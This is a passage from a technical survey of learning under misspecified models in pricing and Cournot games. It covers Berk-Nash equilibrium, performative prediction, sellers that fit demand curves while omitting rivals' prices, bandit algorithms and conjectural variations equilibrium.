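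### Who gains from the error

Believing that the slope is 2 raises profits only if both firms believe it. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) considers a firm that is wrong about the slope and whose rival knows the true one. In this market, a mistaken firm that believes the slope is s produces 1/(1 + 2s). With s = 2, it produces 1/5 and earns 0.08, while its rival produces 2/5 and earns 0.16.

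A firm gains from the opposite mistake if its rival does not make it. If the firm believes s = 0.5, it produces 1/2, the rival cuts back to 1/4, and the mistaken firm earns 0.125, compared with 0.111 at the Nash equilibrium. This is the most it could earn by committing to an output before its rival chose. But if both firms believe s = 0.5, each earns only 0.08. He and Libgober conclude that firms that believe the demand curve is flatter than it is can invade a population of well-informed firms. A firm that merely considers a range of slopes, including the true one, need not gain, because there is an equilibrium in which it learns the truth.

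The rival's response also changes the size of the error's effect. Murooka and Yamamoto (2021), in *Misspecified Bayesian Learning by Strategic Players*, show that a small misperception moves the mistaken player's long-run action by its effect with the rival held fixed, multiplied by

1/(1 − BR_1′BR_2′),

where BR_i′ is the slope of player i's long-run best response, including the change in its beliefs. Near s = 1 both slopes are −1/2 in the Cournot market, so the multiplier is 4/3. A belief in a slope of 1.03 instead of 1 would cut the firm's output by 0.005 if the rival stood still, and cuts it by about 0.0067 once the rival has adjusted.

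Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, prove that in a class of two-player strongly monotone games, if the Nash equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, a player can always earn more in equilibrium by deliberately giving up some of its possible actions. The Cournot market falls outside this class, which requires each player's loss to be convex in both actions together, but a firm there also earns more by ruling out every output below 1/2. It then produces 1/2, and its rival responds with 1/4.

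### A wrong parameter in the right family

Kirman distinguished between a firm that has the right form of price function but the wrong parameters and a firm that has the wrong form. *Distributed computation of equilibria in misspecified convex stochastic Nash games* (Jiang, Shanbhag and Meyn, 2013) starts from this distinction and solves a version of the first case. The firms that assume a slope of 2 fall under the first case, since true demand is also a straight line.

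In their scheme, each player i keeps an estimate θ_i of an unknown parameter whose true value is θ*, and takes two steps in every round:

x_i,t+1 = Π(x_i,t + η_t v̂_i(x_t; θ_i,t))

θ_i,t+1 = Π(θ_i,t − α_t ĝ(θ_i,t)).

The first is an ordinary noisy gradient step that treats the current estimate as true. In the second, ĝ is a noisy gradient of the error with which the parameter fits a separate set of observations. The actions converge to the Nash equilibrium and the estimates to θ*, with probability one, under these assumptions:

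- for every parameter value the players consider, the game is strongly monotone, and its gradients are Lipschitz in the actions and in the parameter;
- the fitting error is strongly convex in the parameter, so it has only one minimum, and its gradient is Lipschitz;
- the players can see each other's actions;
- the noise and the step sizes in both steps meet the usual conditions for noisy gradient play, and the learning steps shrink more slowly than the steps in the game. For example, η_t = t^(−0.9) and α_t = t^(−0.6) will do.

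The proof is a variant of the distance argument. An error in θ_i biases the player's gradient by at most a constant times |θ_i − θ*|, so the bias shrinks as the estimate improves. With suitable step sizes of order 1/t, the expected squared distance to equilibrium falls at rate 1/t, the same rate as if the players had known θ* from the start, but with a larger constant. Learning the parameter first and playing afterwards works less well, because the players must eventually stop learning, and the remaining error then permanently biases their gradients.

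The demanding assumption is that the observations come from outside the game, so they stay informative whatever the players do. Cournot firms that fitted both the intercept and the slope to data from their own market would lack this guarantee, because the fitting error is strongly convex only if total output varies. Once both firms settle at 1/4, every demand line with A = 1/2 + s/2 fits equally well, including the one with s = 2. So a firm with the right family of models can get stuck with the wrong parameter. Jiang and colleagues have a second scheme in which Cournot firms learn from the prices that their own outputs produce, but there only one demand parameter is unknown, and payoff functions and strategy sets are common knowledge.

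### Best fits in the wrong family

If no parameter value makes the model true, more data still leads to a definite answer. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, trace the result to Berk (1966) and White (1982). Suppose that observations are independent draws from a distribution with density q, and that the model allows only the densities q_θ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence,

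KL(θ) = E[log(q(Y)/q_θ(Y))],

measures how badly θ fits, with the average taken over the true distribution. Berk proved that a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the parameters that minimise it, and White proved that maximum-likelihood estimates converge to the minimiser. Statisticians call this the pseudo-true parameter. If the model assumes normal errors with a fixed variance, it is the least-squares fit.

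For example, an observer of repeated tosses of a fair coin who thinks that the probability of heads must be 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 eventually becomes certain that it is 0.6. If the only candidates are 0.25 and 0.75, they fit equally well, and the observer swings forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

In a game, the pseudo-true parameter depends on what the players do, because their actions determine which data they see. Esponda and Pouzo built an equilibrium concept on this dependence in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), which appeared in *Econometrica* in 2016. A profile of strategies is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if every player has a belief about the parameters of its model such that

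- the belief puts weight only on parameters that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the play that the profile generates, and
- the player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies under that belief.

Berk-Nash equilibrium is the same as Nash equilibrium if the players' models are correct and play reveals the parameters that matter. In the Cournot market with normal price shocks, the best-fitting intercept is the average price plus s times total output, and each firm produces 1/(2 + s) in the only Berk-Nash equilibrium.

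The Cournot forecasts are exact, but a Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only that each player use the best-fitting model among those the player considers. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) includes simulations of Cournot firms that fit a linear price model when true demand is slightly curved. The firms end up close to the full-information equilibrium, but some error remains however long they learn, because they can use only linear strategies and the equilibrium strategy is curved.

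If a Bayesian who best responds in every round settles on an action, that action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and the survey reports analogous results for games. But play need not settle, as an example from Nyarko (1991) shows. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist believes that average sales at price p are α − βp, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true averages lie on the line 42 − 4p, whose α and β are both outside these ranges.

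If the monopolist keeps charging 2, its best-fitting demand line is 40 − 3p. This line is exact at a price of 2 but predicts revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the monopolist switches to 10. If it keeps charging 10, every best-fitting line has β of at least 3.1 and predicts revenue of at least 53 at a price of 2, so it switches back. The price never converges, but the fraction of rounds spent at each price does, and in the long run the monopolist charges 10 in one round out of 36. At that frequency, the best-fitting line predicts the same profit at both prices.

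An equilibrium may not attract play from every starting point, even if it is strictly better than the alternatives. When a single learner has finitely many actions and outcomes and starts with beliefs close to the best fit, play stays at an action with high probability if and only if that action is the unique best choice under every best-fitting belief. When play does not settle, researchers approximate how often each action is played with a continuous-time system. If one equilibrium attracts every path of that system, the frequencies converge to it. Esponda and Pouzo note that such systems can be hard to solve when there are many actions, and that the method cannot rule out convergence to an unstable equilibrium.

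Convergence theorems also may not capture large temporary departures from equilibrium. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), each of two price-setting firms weighs a model in which its rival's price is constant against one in which the rival responds to the firm's own price. Under either model, the stable outcome of learning is the Nash price. In simulations, though, both prices sometimes rise almost to the monopoly price within a few periods, stay there for a while, and then fall as the firms undercut each other. This happens only when the firms use the model in which the rival responds. Presumably, a chance run of joint price changes makes each firm appear to follow the other.

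### One seller with a wrong demand curve

A model from the wrong family can still lead to the right decision. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, study a single seller who fits a straight line to a demand curve λ(p) of unknown shape. In each stage, the seller charges p for some rounds and p + δ for the same number of rounds. The seller then draws the line α − βp through average sales at the two prices and moves to α/(2β), which would be the best price if the line were the true demand curve.

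For small δ and little noise, β is close to −λ′(p), and the next price is approximately

p + r′(p)/(2|λ′(p)|),

where r(p) = pλ(p) is true revenue. The seller is therefore doing gradient ascent on its true revenue without intending to. Suppose that demand is e^(−p/2), for which the best price is 2. A seller who starts at 4 moves to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, halving its error each time. The line it fits at a price of 2 predicts no sales at all at a price of 4, where true sales are 0.135. This does no harm, since only the level and slope of demand near the current price enter the calculation.

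Besbes and Zeevi prove that the price converges to the true optimum if δ shrinks to zero, the stages become long enough to average out the noise, and λ|λ″| stays below 2(λ′)², which limits how sharply the demand curve bends. With well-chosen stages, the revenue lost over T rounds is at most of order √T(log T)². Even a seller who knew that demand was linear could not guarantee a loss below order √T. In their simulations over 1,000 rounds with moderate noise, the linear rule earned 95 or 96 per cent of the best possible revenue, whether true demand was linear, exponential or logit.

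The result depends on the model having two free parameters. If the seller fixes the intercept at 1, the true demand at a price of zero, and refits only the slope, its price settles where sales are 1/2. With exponential demand this price is 1.39, and the seller loses about 6 per cent of its revenue. The Cournot firms have the same problem, since one parameter can match the level of demand or its slope, but not both. With other demand curves the price oscillates indefinitely, and the seller could mistake the effects of its own price changes for changes in the market.

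Old data can also distort the estimates. Besbes and Zeevi simulated a seller who faced the same exponential demand and fitted the line to every past observation. When the seller started at a price of 4.5, the most common price after 10,000 rounds was 2.75, because early sales at high prices still affected the fitted slope.

Omitting rivals from the model can also bias the estimates, for the same reason that correlated experiments did. If the outputs of two Cournot firms always move together and each firm's model omits the other firm, refitting both parameters gives a slope of 2 instead of 1.

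### Learners who take their data as given

Some learners ignore their own influence on the data altogether. For example, a navigation app may train on recorded travel times without accounting for the traffic its recommendations cause. Research on performative prediction studies such learners, and *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends it to several competing players.

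Player i chooses x_i to minimize its average loss on data z_i, which come from a distribution D_i(x) that depends on everyone's decisions. The gradient of the average loss is the sum of the effect of x_i on the loss with the data distribution held fixed and the effect of x_i through changes in that distribution. A player who retrains on the latest data uses only the first part. Play can then settle at a performatively stable point, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which every player's data distribution is fixed at the one that point generates. Each player's decision there is the best one for the data it sees, but the player might do better by accounting for how a different decision would change the data.

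The Cournot market shows the difference if each firm also has a cost of 2q_i². A firm that takes the latest price P as given produces P/4. At the stable point, both firms produce 1/6 and the price is 2/3, while at the Nash equilibrium they produce 1/7 and the price is 5/7. Ignoring one's effect on the price, which is the same as believing that the demand slope is zero, leaves each firm with a profit of 0.056 instead of 0.061. In the price duopoly, sellers who took their recorded sales as given would raise their prices to whatever upper limit was set.

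Convergence to the stable point depends on the number

ρ = √(Σ_i (β_iγ_i/α)²),

where β_i limits how fast player i's loss gradient changes with its data, γ_i limits how fast its data change with the players' decisions, and α is the strong monotonicity constant of the frozen game. Narang and colleagues prove that if ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. In the Cournot example ρ is 1/2, and one round of retraining halves an error that both firms share. With a cost of only q_i²/2, ρ would be 2 and the same error would double each round, with its sign reversed.

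Low regret on recorded data leads to the same kind of outcome. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if every player runs a no-regret algorithm on its observed losses, the distribution of play is performatively stable to within the largest average regret of any player. This regret does not account for how the data would have changed if the player had acted differently. Firms that produce 1/6 have zero regret at the recorded price, although each could gain about 0.002 per round by producing slightly less.

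Players who want to reach the Nash equilibrium must estimate the missing part of the gradient. Narang and colleagues give conditions under which the full game is strongly monotone, so that the payoff-based methods described earlier apply. If the data depend linearly on the decisions, players can alternate between estimating that dependence and taking gradient steps with the estimate. This improves the rate for the expected squared distance to equilibrium from n^(−1/2) to 1/n.

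## Sellers who ignore rivals' prices and stop experimenting

A single seller can fit a straight line to its own sales and still find the best price for a curved demand function, provided it keeps varying its price a little. In the duopoly, each seller's sales also depend on the other's price. Suppose that both sellers ignore this. Each fits the line q = α + βp to its own past prices and sales by least squares, then charges the price that would maximise profit if the line were correct. Baek and colleagues argue that many firms price in roughly this way, because they cannot see their rivals' prices in time or because they prefer a simple model. After an initial period of varied prices, the sellers stop experimenting.

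### The fitted slope

The least-squares slope is the covariance of sales with price, divided by the variance of price. With true demand q_i = a − b p_i + c p_j, and a record long enough for random shocks to average out, this gives

β_i = −b + c k_i, where k_i = Cov(p_i, p_j)/Var(p_i).

The term c k_i is the omitted-variable bias. If the rival's price tends to be high when seller i's price is high, seller i loses fewer sales at high prices than it would if the rival's price stayed fixed. Seller i's data omit the rival's price, so it underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price. In the duopoly, the estimated slope is −1 + 0.5k_i, which equals the true slope of −1 only if the two prices are uncorrelated.

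A least-squares line passes through the averages of the data. If m_i and m_j are the sellers' average past prices, the intercept is a + c m_j − c k_i m_i, and the price that looks best is

p_i = (a + c m_j − c k_i m_i) / (2(b − c k_i)).

With k_i = 0, this is the best response to the rival's average past price, or 0.5 + 0.25m_j in the duopoly. A positive k_i raises the price above that best response.

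Now let both sellers have the same average price and the same variance, so that k_i is simply the correlation ρ between their past prices. They stop changing their prices when the rule returns the average itself, which happens at

p = a/(2b − c(1 + ρ)).

In the duopoly this price is 1/(1.5 − 0.5ρ), the same formula as for sellers whose experiments have correlation ρ. The formulas match because in both cases a seller measures what happens when its own price rises and its rival's price rises by ρ times as much. Baek and colleagues point out that this is also the Nash price of a game in which each seller maximises its own profit plus ρ times its rival's.

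Once sellers stop experimenting, though, ρ depends on the correlation in their old data rather than in new experiments, and most of that correlation may come from their own earlier price changes.

### Prices that confirm themselves

Kirman studied this problem from 1975 on, using two competing sellers who did not realise that their demand depended on each other's prices. As Bischi and colleagues recount, he found that the sellers' beliefs could lead the market away from the full-information equilibrium, to an outcome that depended on where they started.

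Any pair of prices at which both sellers have positive sales can last. If seller i believes its demand is the line through its current price p_i and sales q_i with slope −q_i/p_i, its price looks optimal and its sales match the line's prediction, so new observations don't change the line. In *Learning Cycles in Bertrand Competition with Differentiated Commodities and Competing Learning Rules*, Anufriev, Kopányi and Tuinstra (2012) call such a point a self-sustaining equilibrium, Brousseau and Kirman's term, and extend the idea to any number of firms and to curved demand. In 1,000 simulated duopolies with random starting prices, nearly all the final prices lay in the self-sustaining set, widely scattered but not filling it.

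The sellers cannot reach every point in the set because the slopes k_1 and k_2 constrain each other. At a rest point, k_i must equal (b − q_i/p_i)/c. Both slopes share one covariance, so they have the same sign, and their product is the squared correlation, which cannot exceed one. In the duopoly, k_i is positive exactly when seller i charges more than its best response, so either both sellers charge more than their best responses or both charge less.

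Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, asked whether a monopoly model fitted to data from a competitive market might implicitly account for competition, as some people in revenue management had conjectured. They considered two sellers under various assumptions about what each knows and how it estimates the rest. Depending on the case, prices converge to the Nash equilibrium, to the cooperative solution, or to one of many possible limits that depend on the initial conditions.

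The running example can produce all three results. If each seller knows its own true slope, −1, and estimates only the intercept, its estimate is 1 + 0.5m_j. Half of that is the best response to the rival's average price, so prices converge to 2/3. If each seller instead knows that the intercept in the demand equation is 1 and estimates only the slope, it can settle only where its sales are 1/2, like the single seller who fixed its intercept. Both can sell 1/2 only if both charge 1, so their only rest point is the monopoly price.

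If the sellers estimate both the intercept and the slope of demand, the price they settle on depends on the prices they have already charged. If both charge 0.4 in one round and 0.6 in the next, each sells 0.8 and then 0.7, fits the line 1 − 0.5p, and charges 1 from then on. If instead one charges 0.4 while the other charges 0.6, and they swap in the next round, each sells 0.9 at the low price and 0.6 at the high one, fits 1.5 − 1.5p, and charges 0.5. Each then sells 0.75, as the line predicts, so the price stays there. Every common price between 0.5 and 1 can persist after some history of prices. With more sellers, the lower end of this range moves up towards the Nash price, because many prices cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another.

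Cooper and colleagues show that sellers can earn more with the wrong model than at the Nash equilibrium, as these sellers do at a price of 1. Baek and colleagues object that such results only identify which prices can persist. When sellers know neither the intercept nor the slope, Cooper and colleagues' proof constructs a three-round history for each target price, but it doesn't show which price would follow from the kind of data sellers actually start with.

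### How independent experiments lead to correlated prices

Baek and colleagues answer that question for sellers whose early prices are unrelated. For the first K rounds, each seller i draws its prices independently from a distribution with mean μ_i. For the next T rounds, each seller refits its line to all its data after every round and charges the price that the line implies is best, within fixed limits. If the line slopes upwards, the seller charges the upper limit. The K rounds represent the data a seller has when it adopts the method, such as prices a manager set by hand. They can also represent initial beliefs, since a Bayesian seller with a suitable normal prior sets the same prices.

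These sellers' data contain no correlation at the start, so their first fitted slopes are right, and each begins by charging the best response to its rival's average price. If the correlation stayed at zero, they would keep doing this and converge to the Nash price of 2/3.

The correlation appears because both sellers adjust at the same time. Suppose both explored prices around 0.5. Each fits the demand line 1.25 − p, moves to 0.625 and expects to sell 0.625 units. Because the rival has also moved to 0.625, each sells 0.6875 instead. Each seller takes this as evidence that customers are insensitive to price and raises its price again. The same mistake occurs when prices fall. Sellers who explored around 0.8 fit 1.4 − p, cut to 0.7 and expect to sell 0.7. They sell 0.65, because the rival has also cut its price, and conclude that price cuts attract few customers.

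To follow this process over many rounds, Baek and colleagues let K and T grow in proportion. The randomness then averages out, and the sellers' prices converge in probability to the path of a differential equation. Let time τ be the total number of rounds so far divided by K, so that exploration ends at τ = 1. Let U_i be seller i's average price to date, V_ii its accumulated variance, V_ij the accumulated covariance, and P_i the price it currently charges. Then

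dU_i/dτ = (P_i − U_i)/τ and dV_ij/dτ = (P_i − U_i)(P_j − U_j),

where the second equation also covers i = j. The price rule gives P_i, with the averages U in place of m and with k_i = V_ij/V_ii. At τ = 1 the averages equal the exploration means and the covariance is zero. After that, the covariance grows whenever both sellers are on the same side of their own averages.

Whether the sellers start on the same side of their best responses depends on their exploration means. Baek and colleagues define two "best-response cones". In the upper cone, each seller explores above its best response to the other's mean, so both begin by cutting their prices. In the lower cone, each explores below it, so both begin by raising them. In the duopoly, means of 0.75 and 0.85 lie in the upper cone, and means of 0.5 and 0.6 in the lower one. Means of 0.5 and 0.8 lie in neither, since the first seller would raise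 its price and the second would cut its price.

Their main theorem holds for any number of symmetric sellers. If the sellers start in the upper cone, all prices are above the Nash price at every later time, and if they start in the lower cone, all prices rise above it after a finite time.

Most of the proof consists of showing that the correlation lasts. In the upper cone, both sellers charge less than their own past averages. To charge more than its average, seller 1 would first have to charge exactly its average. At that moment its new price adds nothing to its variance or to the covariance, so its fitted slope is momentarily fixed. Its intercept depends on the rival's average price, which is still falling, so seller 1's price cannot be rising. The same argument applies to seller 2 and to the lower cone, so neither seller can be the first to cross its average. The product (P_1 − U_1)(P_2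 − U_2) therefore never turns negative, and the covariance never falls.

Each seller therefore always charges at least the best response to its rival's average price. If the averages settled with the lower one below 2/3, the best response for the seller with the lower average would be above that average. That seller would keep charging more than its average, so the average could not have settled. Prices coming from the lower cone also cannot stop exactly at 2/3, because by then the covariance is positive, and with a positive covariance the price rule sets a price above 2/3 when both averages are 2/3.

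If exploration means can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the two cones cover five twelfths of the possible pairs in the duopoly, and Baek and colleagues prove that they cover at least a quarter in any duopoly of this type. With many sellers, the share depends heavily on how the means are distributed. If each seller's mean were drawn independently from the whole range, the chance of landing in a cone would shrink exponentially with the number of sellers. Baek and colleagues instead assume that two sellers' means set the ends of a price band and that the others fall between them. The chance is then at least 37.5 per cent for two sellers with the duopoly's parameters, and this lower bound rises to about 43 per cent for very many sellers. The assumption is plausible, since firms tend to test prices near those they already see in the market.

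Sellers who start outside the cones may or may not end up with high prices. Baek and colleagues prove that prices in a duopoly converge from any exploration means, and that the limit lies in one of the cones or on its edge, as the shared sign of k_1 and k_2 suggests. Some of these limits are below the Nash price. If the sellers then repeated the procedure with new exploration around a limit inside a cone, the main theorem would apply and their prices would end up above the Nash price.

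### How high prices go

When both sellers explore around the same mean s with the same variance σ², the model reduces to a single price path. Every later price adds the same amount to the variance and to the covariance, so the difference between them stays at σ². Let w be the covariance divided by σ², and u the common average price. In the duopoly, the price rule becomes

P = (1 + w + 0.5u)/(2 + w).

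With w = 0 this is the best response to u, and as w grows it approaches the monopoly price of 1. Prices stop moving when P = u, which requires

w = (1.5u − 1)/(1 − u).

An average price of 0.8 requires w = 1, meaning that the covariance equals the exploration variance. If σ is small, a tiny joint movement creates that much covariance. Baek and colleagues show that the average can never move further from s than the square root of the covariance, so sellers who start at 0.8 stop very close to it. Their first small price cuts create enough covariance to convince them to stop cutting.

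Sellers who start below the Nash price have no such resting point nearby, because w would have to be negative. They must raise their average price to at least 2/3. If they start at 0.5, that is a rise of at least 1/6, which produces a covariance of at least 1/36, much larger than a small σ². By the time they pass 2/3, each seller's data look as though the rival always matches its price, and they continue almost to 1.

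In the limit of an unlimited horizon followed by vanishing exploration noise, the theorem gives these final prices:

| Exploration mean s | Final price |
|---|---|
| below the Nash price | monopoly price |
| from the Nash price to the monopoly price | s |
| above the monopoly price | monopoly price |

If the monopoly price exceeds the upper limit on prices, the limit replaces it in the table. The last row cannot occur in the running example, where the highest allowed price is 1.

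Oddly, the result implies that sellers whose early prices were too low end up with the highest prices, while sellers who explored slightly above the Nash price stay roughly where they were. It also implies a sharp jump at 2/3, which exists only in the limit.

With σ = 0.05, sellers who start at 0.5 still end at 0.995 or higher, and those who start at 0.8 end at about 0.77. For the start at 0.5, the differential equation takes both prices from 0.625 after 100 rounds of exploration to more than 0.9 within 30 more rounds. More exploration noise brings prices closer to Nash, because it gives each seller more price variation unrelated to the rival's.

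### Simulations and a rental market

The theorems describe very long records, so Baek and colleagues also simulated the original process in the duopoly with finite records. They ran each case 2,500 times with exploration noise of 0.05 and random demand shocks of the same size. When sellers explored for 10 rounds and then exploited for 50, the average final prices were a blurred version of those from the differential equation. With 100 rounds of exploration and 500 of exploitation, the match was visibly closer.

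One case shows how the blurring affects individual sellers. Both explored prices around 0.66 for 100 rounds and then followed the rule until round 10,000. Prices stayed near 2/3 in roughly a quarter of the runs and moved close to 1 in the rest, a split that an average over all runs would hide. The starting price is only 0.007 below the Nash price, and the average of 100 exploratory prices varies by about 0.005 from run to run, so chance puts some runs on the other side of the jump. When the sellers started at 0.75 and 0.85, away from the jump, final prices clustered around one value.

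With ten sellers whose exploration means clustered in a common band, the average final price was above 2/3 for 78.6 per cent of the bands tested. Some averages fell below the Nash price, but the lowest was 0.652, and the highest was 1.

To move away from linear demand and identical sellers, Baek and colleagues built a model of apartment rents in central Boston. It has 801 representative apartments, each run by an independent seller, and 920 representative households that differ in their sensitivity to rent. Demand follows a logit model, in which each household's chance of choosing an apartment depends on all the rents. The model's parameters come from a study of rental pricing by Calder-Wang and Kim (2024). Each seller fits a simpler logit curve that includes only its own rent. Baek and colleagues chose each apartment's cost so that the rents observed in survey data were the Nash equilibrium.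 Joint profit maximisation would raise rents by about 25 per cent.

After 50 rounds of exploration and 450 of exploitation, the median rent was above Nash for most of the exploration levels tested, which ran from 20 per cent below the observed rents to 30 per cent above. Rents ended closest to Nash when sellers explored near the Nash level. As in the symmetric theorem, they ended higher when sellers explored further from it in either direction, and the increase was steeper when sellers explored too low. In runs with moderate noise, the median rent was above Nash after five rounds of exploitation, and most of the rise had happened by the 50th.

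These simulations support the claim that the effect does not depend on linear demand or identical products. They are not evidence about actual rents in Boston, because the calibration assumes that observed rents are competitive and the simulated sellers follow the pricing rule only because the researchers programmed them to.

### Algorithms that fit no demand curve

Some pricing algorithms keep a score for each price they might charge instead of estimating a demand curve. These are called bandit algorithms, and their only feedback is the profit from the price actually charged. A well-known example, UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each price by its average profit so far plus a bonus, which is larger for prices it has rarely tried. It then charges the price with the highest score.

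UCB is deterministic, apart from how some versions break ties, so two identical sellers who use it soon make the same choices if their profits contain no noise. Baek and colleagues report that in such a setting, studied by Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), the two algorithms' internal records coincide after two rounds, and their prices move together from the third round. Douglas and others (2024) extended this result to all symmetric deterministic bandit algorithms.

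If the two sellers in the duopoly changed prices in lockstep, they would settle on the monopoly price, as sellers with perfectly correlated experiments do. This is consistent with the theorem that vanishing regret leads to the Nash price in this market, because UCB's usual regret guarantee does not apply here. That guarantee assumes that each price's profit comes from a fixed distribution, and a rival that changes its price at the same moment violates that assumption.

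The link can persist even when the algorithms randomize. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies a prisoner's dilemma between two Q-learning algorithms. Each picks the action with the best estimated payoff, except that with a small probability it picks at random, independently of the other. When both defect, their estimates for defection fall. They rarely try cooperation during this phase, so its estimate stays near the value it had when both were cooperating, and both soon cooperate again. They end up cycling between the two actions, cooperating most of the time.

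This happens because the algorithm updates its estimate for an action only when it plays that action, so the estimates for rarely used actions go out of date. Algorithms that update all their estimates at the same speed learn to avoid dominated actions. Old observations also mislead sellers who fit a linear demand curve, because each seller treats sales from when its rival charged less as part of the same demand curve as its recent sales.

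A large class of algorithms reaches the Nash price. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, study "mean-based" algorithms, which almost never choose a price if another would have earned clearly more on average against the rivals' actual past prices. Multiplicative weights and some versions of EXP3 are mean-based. They prove that if all players use such algorithms in a finite game, play converges to the actions that survive the repeated removal of dominated ones. In symmetric price competition on a grid of prices, with linear demand, logit demand or demand that goes entirely to the cheapest seller, only the Nash price or its immediate neighbours survive.

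In the duopoly, the best response to any price between 0 and 1 lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so both sellers eventually stop charging anything else. The best response to a price in that range lies between 0.625 and 0.6875, and each further step shrinks the range around 2/3 to a quarter of its width. The argument works because a mean-based algorithm compares prices against the same history of rival prices. A seller with a fitted line instead compares the profit from a high price in one round with the profit from a low price in another, when the rival may have been charging a different price.

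Bichler and colleagues also tested algorithms that their theorem does not cover, including UCB, Thompson sampling and a faster version of EXP3. They consider the version of EXP3 in the theorem impractical because it keeps exploring for so long. They used five markets with 21 possible prices and ran each pairing ten times for 250,000 rounds. Prices stayed high only when UCB played against itself, and even then the outcome varied widely between runs. Pairs of different algorithms ended near the Nash price, though prices were slightly higher when UCB played against a learner that explores at random. With more than three sellers, UCB's effect on prices was much weaker. In a separate comparison, Q-learning also produced high prices against itself.

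They conclude that sustained high prices may be less of a concern when sellers choose different algorithms independently. That seems right for the algorithms they tested, but they did not test a fitted demand curve. Baek and colleagues' sellers don't need common software or synchronised random numbers to sustain high prices, as long as their models all omit rivals' prices.

The outcome does change if only one seller ignores its rival's price. Suppose seller 1 fits a line to its own sales while seller 2 follows its true payoff gradient and has fully adjusted to each price in seller 1's data. Seller 2's price is then 0.5 + 0.25p_1, so k_1 is 0.25. Seller 1 fits the demand line 1.25 − 0.875p_1 and charges 0.714, the same price as the seller who committed in advance against a no-regret rival. Seller 2 earns 0.460 and seller 1 earns 0.446.

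Anufriev and colleagues find a similar pattern in markets that mix the two methods. Sellers who follow their gradients settle at the best response to the prices the curve-fitters have reached, and they typically earn more than the curve-fitters do on average. When sellers can switch methods, the higher profits draw more of them to gradient learning. But with a large enough step size, a market with many gradient learners becomes unstable and their profits fall. Some then go back to fitting curves, and the cycle can start again.

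## Sellers who ignore rivals' prices and keep experimenting

The sellers whose prices stuck above the Nash price experimented for a while and then stopped, so their later data contained little except their joint price changes. If sellers keep experimenting, they keep adding variation to their data, and their prices can return to 2/3 even if each seller's model still omits the other's price. Whether this happens depends on whether the experiments are independent, how quickly they fade and how long the sellers keep old data.

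### Learning in batches

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study sellers who divide time into batches of rounds. Each seller keeps a regular price for a whole batch and works in three steps:

1. In every round it charges its regular price plus δz_i, where δ is the size of the experiment and z_i is a random number, such as +1 or −1.
2. At the end of the batch it fits a linear demand function by least squares, using only the data from that batch. The function contains its own price and the prices of whichever rivals it can see.
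3. It works out which price would maximise its revenue if the fitted function were right and the rivals it sees kept charging their average prices. It then moves its regular price a fraction u of the way there.

Suppose both sellers in the duopoly have a regular price of 0.8 and average sales of 0.6, and neither sees the other's price. If their price experiments are independent, each correctly estimates that its demand has a slope of −1, fits the demand line 1.4 − p, and moves its price toward 0.7. If the experiments have a correlation of 0.5, each estimates a slope of −0.75, fits the line 1.2 − 0.75p, and concludes that 0.8 is already the best price.

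Sellers may differ in which rivals' prices they see. A small shop might track a dominant seller that does not track it, and a seller on one platform might see every price there but none elsewhere. The model covers every pattern, from sellers who see no rival's price to sellers who see them all.

### Conjectural variations equilibrium

The sellers at 0.8 behave as if each expected the other to match half of any price change. A concept that Bowley introduced in 1924 describes this outcome. Suppose seller i believes that when it raises its price by a small amount, rival j's price rises by A_ij times as much. Prices are in a conjectural variations equilibrium if no seller expects to gain from a price change, given these beliefs. With q_i for seller i's demand, the condition at prices inside the limits is

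q_i + p_i (∂q_i/∂p_i + Σ_j A_ij ∂q_i/∂p_j) = 0 for every seller i.

In the duopoly this becomes 1 − 2p_i + 0.5p_j + 0.5A_ij p_i = 0. The solution is the Nash price if both conjectures are 0 and the monopoly price if both are 1.

Light and Wang derive the conjectures from the regressions. Their sellers hold no beliefs about rivals and may not even know that rivals exist. This avoids a standard objection to the concept, that the conjectures are psychological assumptions that need not match how rivals really respond. If seller i sees rival j's price, A_ij is zero, because the regression accounts for that price directly. Otherwise, A_ij is the coefficient on seller i's own experiments when rival j's experiments are regressed on all the experiments seller i can see, including its own. When neither seller in the duopoly sees the other's price and their experiments are the same size, both conjectures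 equal the correlation ρ, which gives the limit price 1/(1.5 − 0.5ρ) again.

Any method that learns average sales at each observed price also averages over the unseen rival prices that tend to accompany it, so the mechanism does not depend on fitting a straight line.

Besides shared software, Light and Wang give another reason why experiments may move together without coordination. Marketplaces limit how often programs may update prices, which pushes them towards the same clock times. For example, suppose two sellers' shared software gives each a 70 per cent chance of charging its test price in half of the rounds and a 30 per cent chance in the others, so that each charges it in half of all rounds. Each conjecture is then 0.16, and in the duopoly prices settle at 0.704.

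### When prices converge, and how fast

Light and Wang prove that regular prices converge to the conjectural variations equilibrium under these main conditions:

- The variances and covariances of the experiments settle down over time, and the prices a seller sees do not move in such lockstep that a regression cannot separate them.
- Every seller's fitted demand slopes downwards in the long run.
- The experiments shrink to zero at the same rate for all sellers, but slowly enough that δ√I/log I goes to infinity, where I is the length of the batch.
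- The price each seller aims for does not react too strongly to current prices. If every price changes by at most some amount, every target must change by less than that amount.

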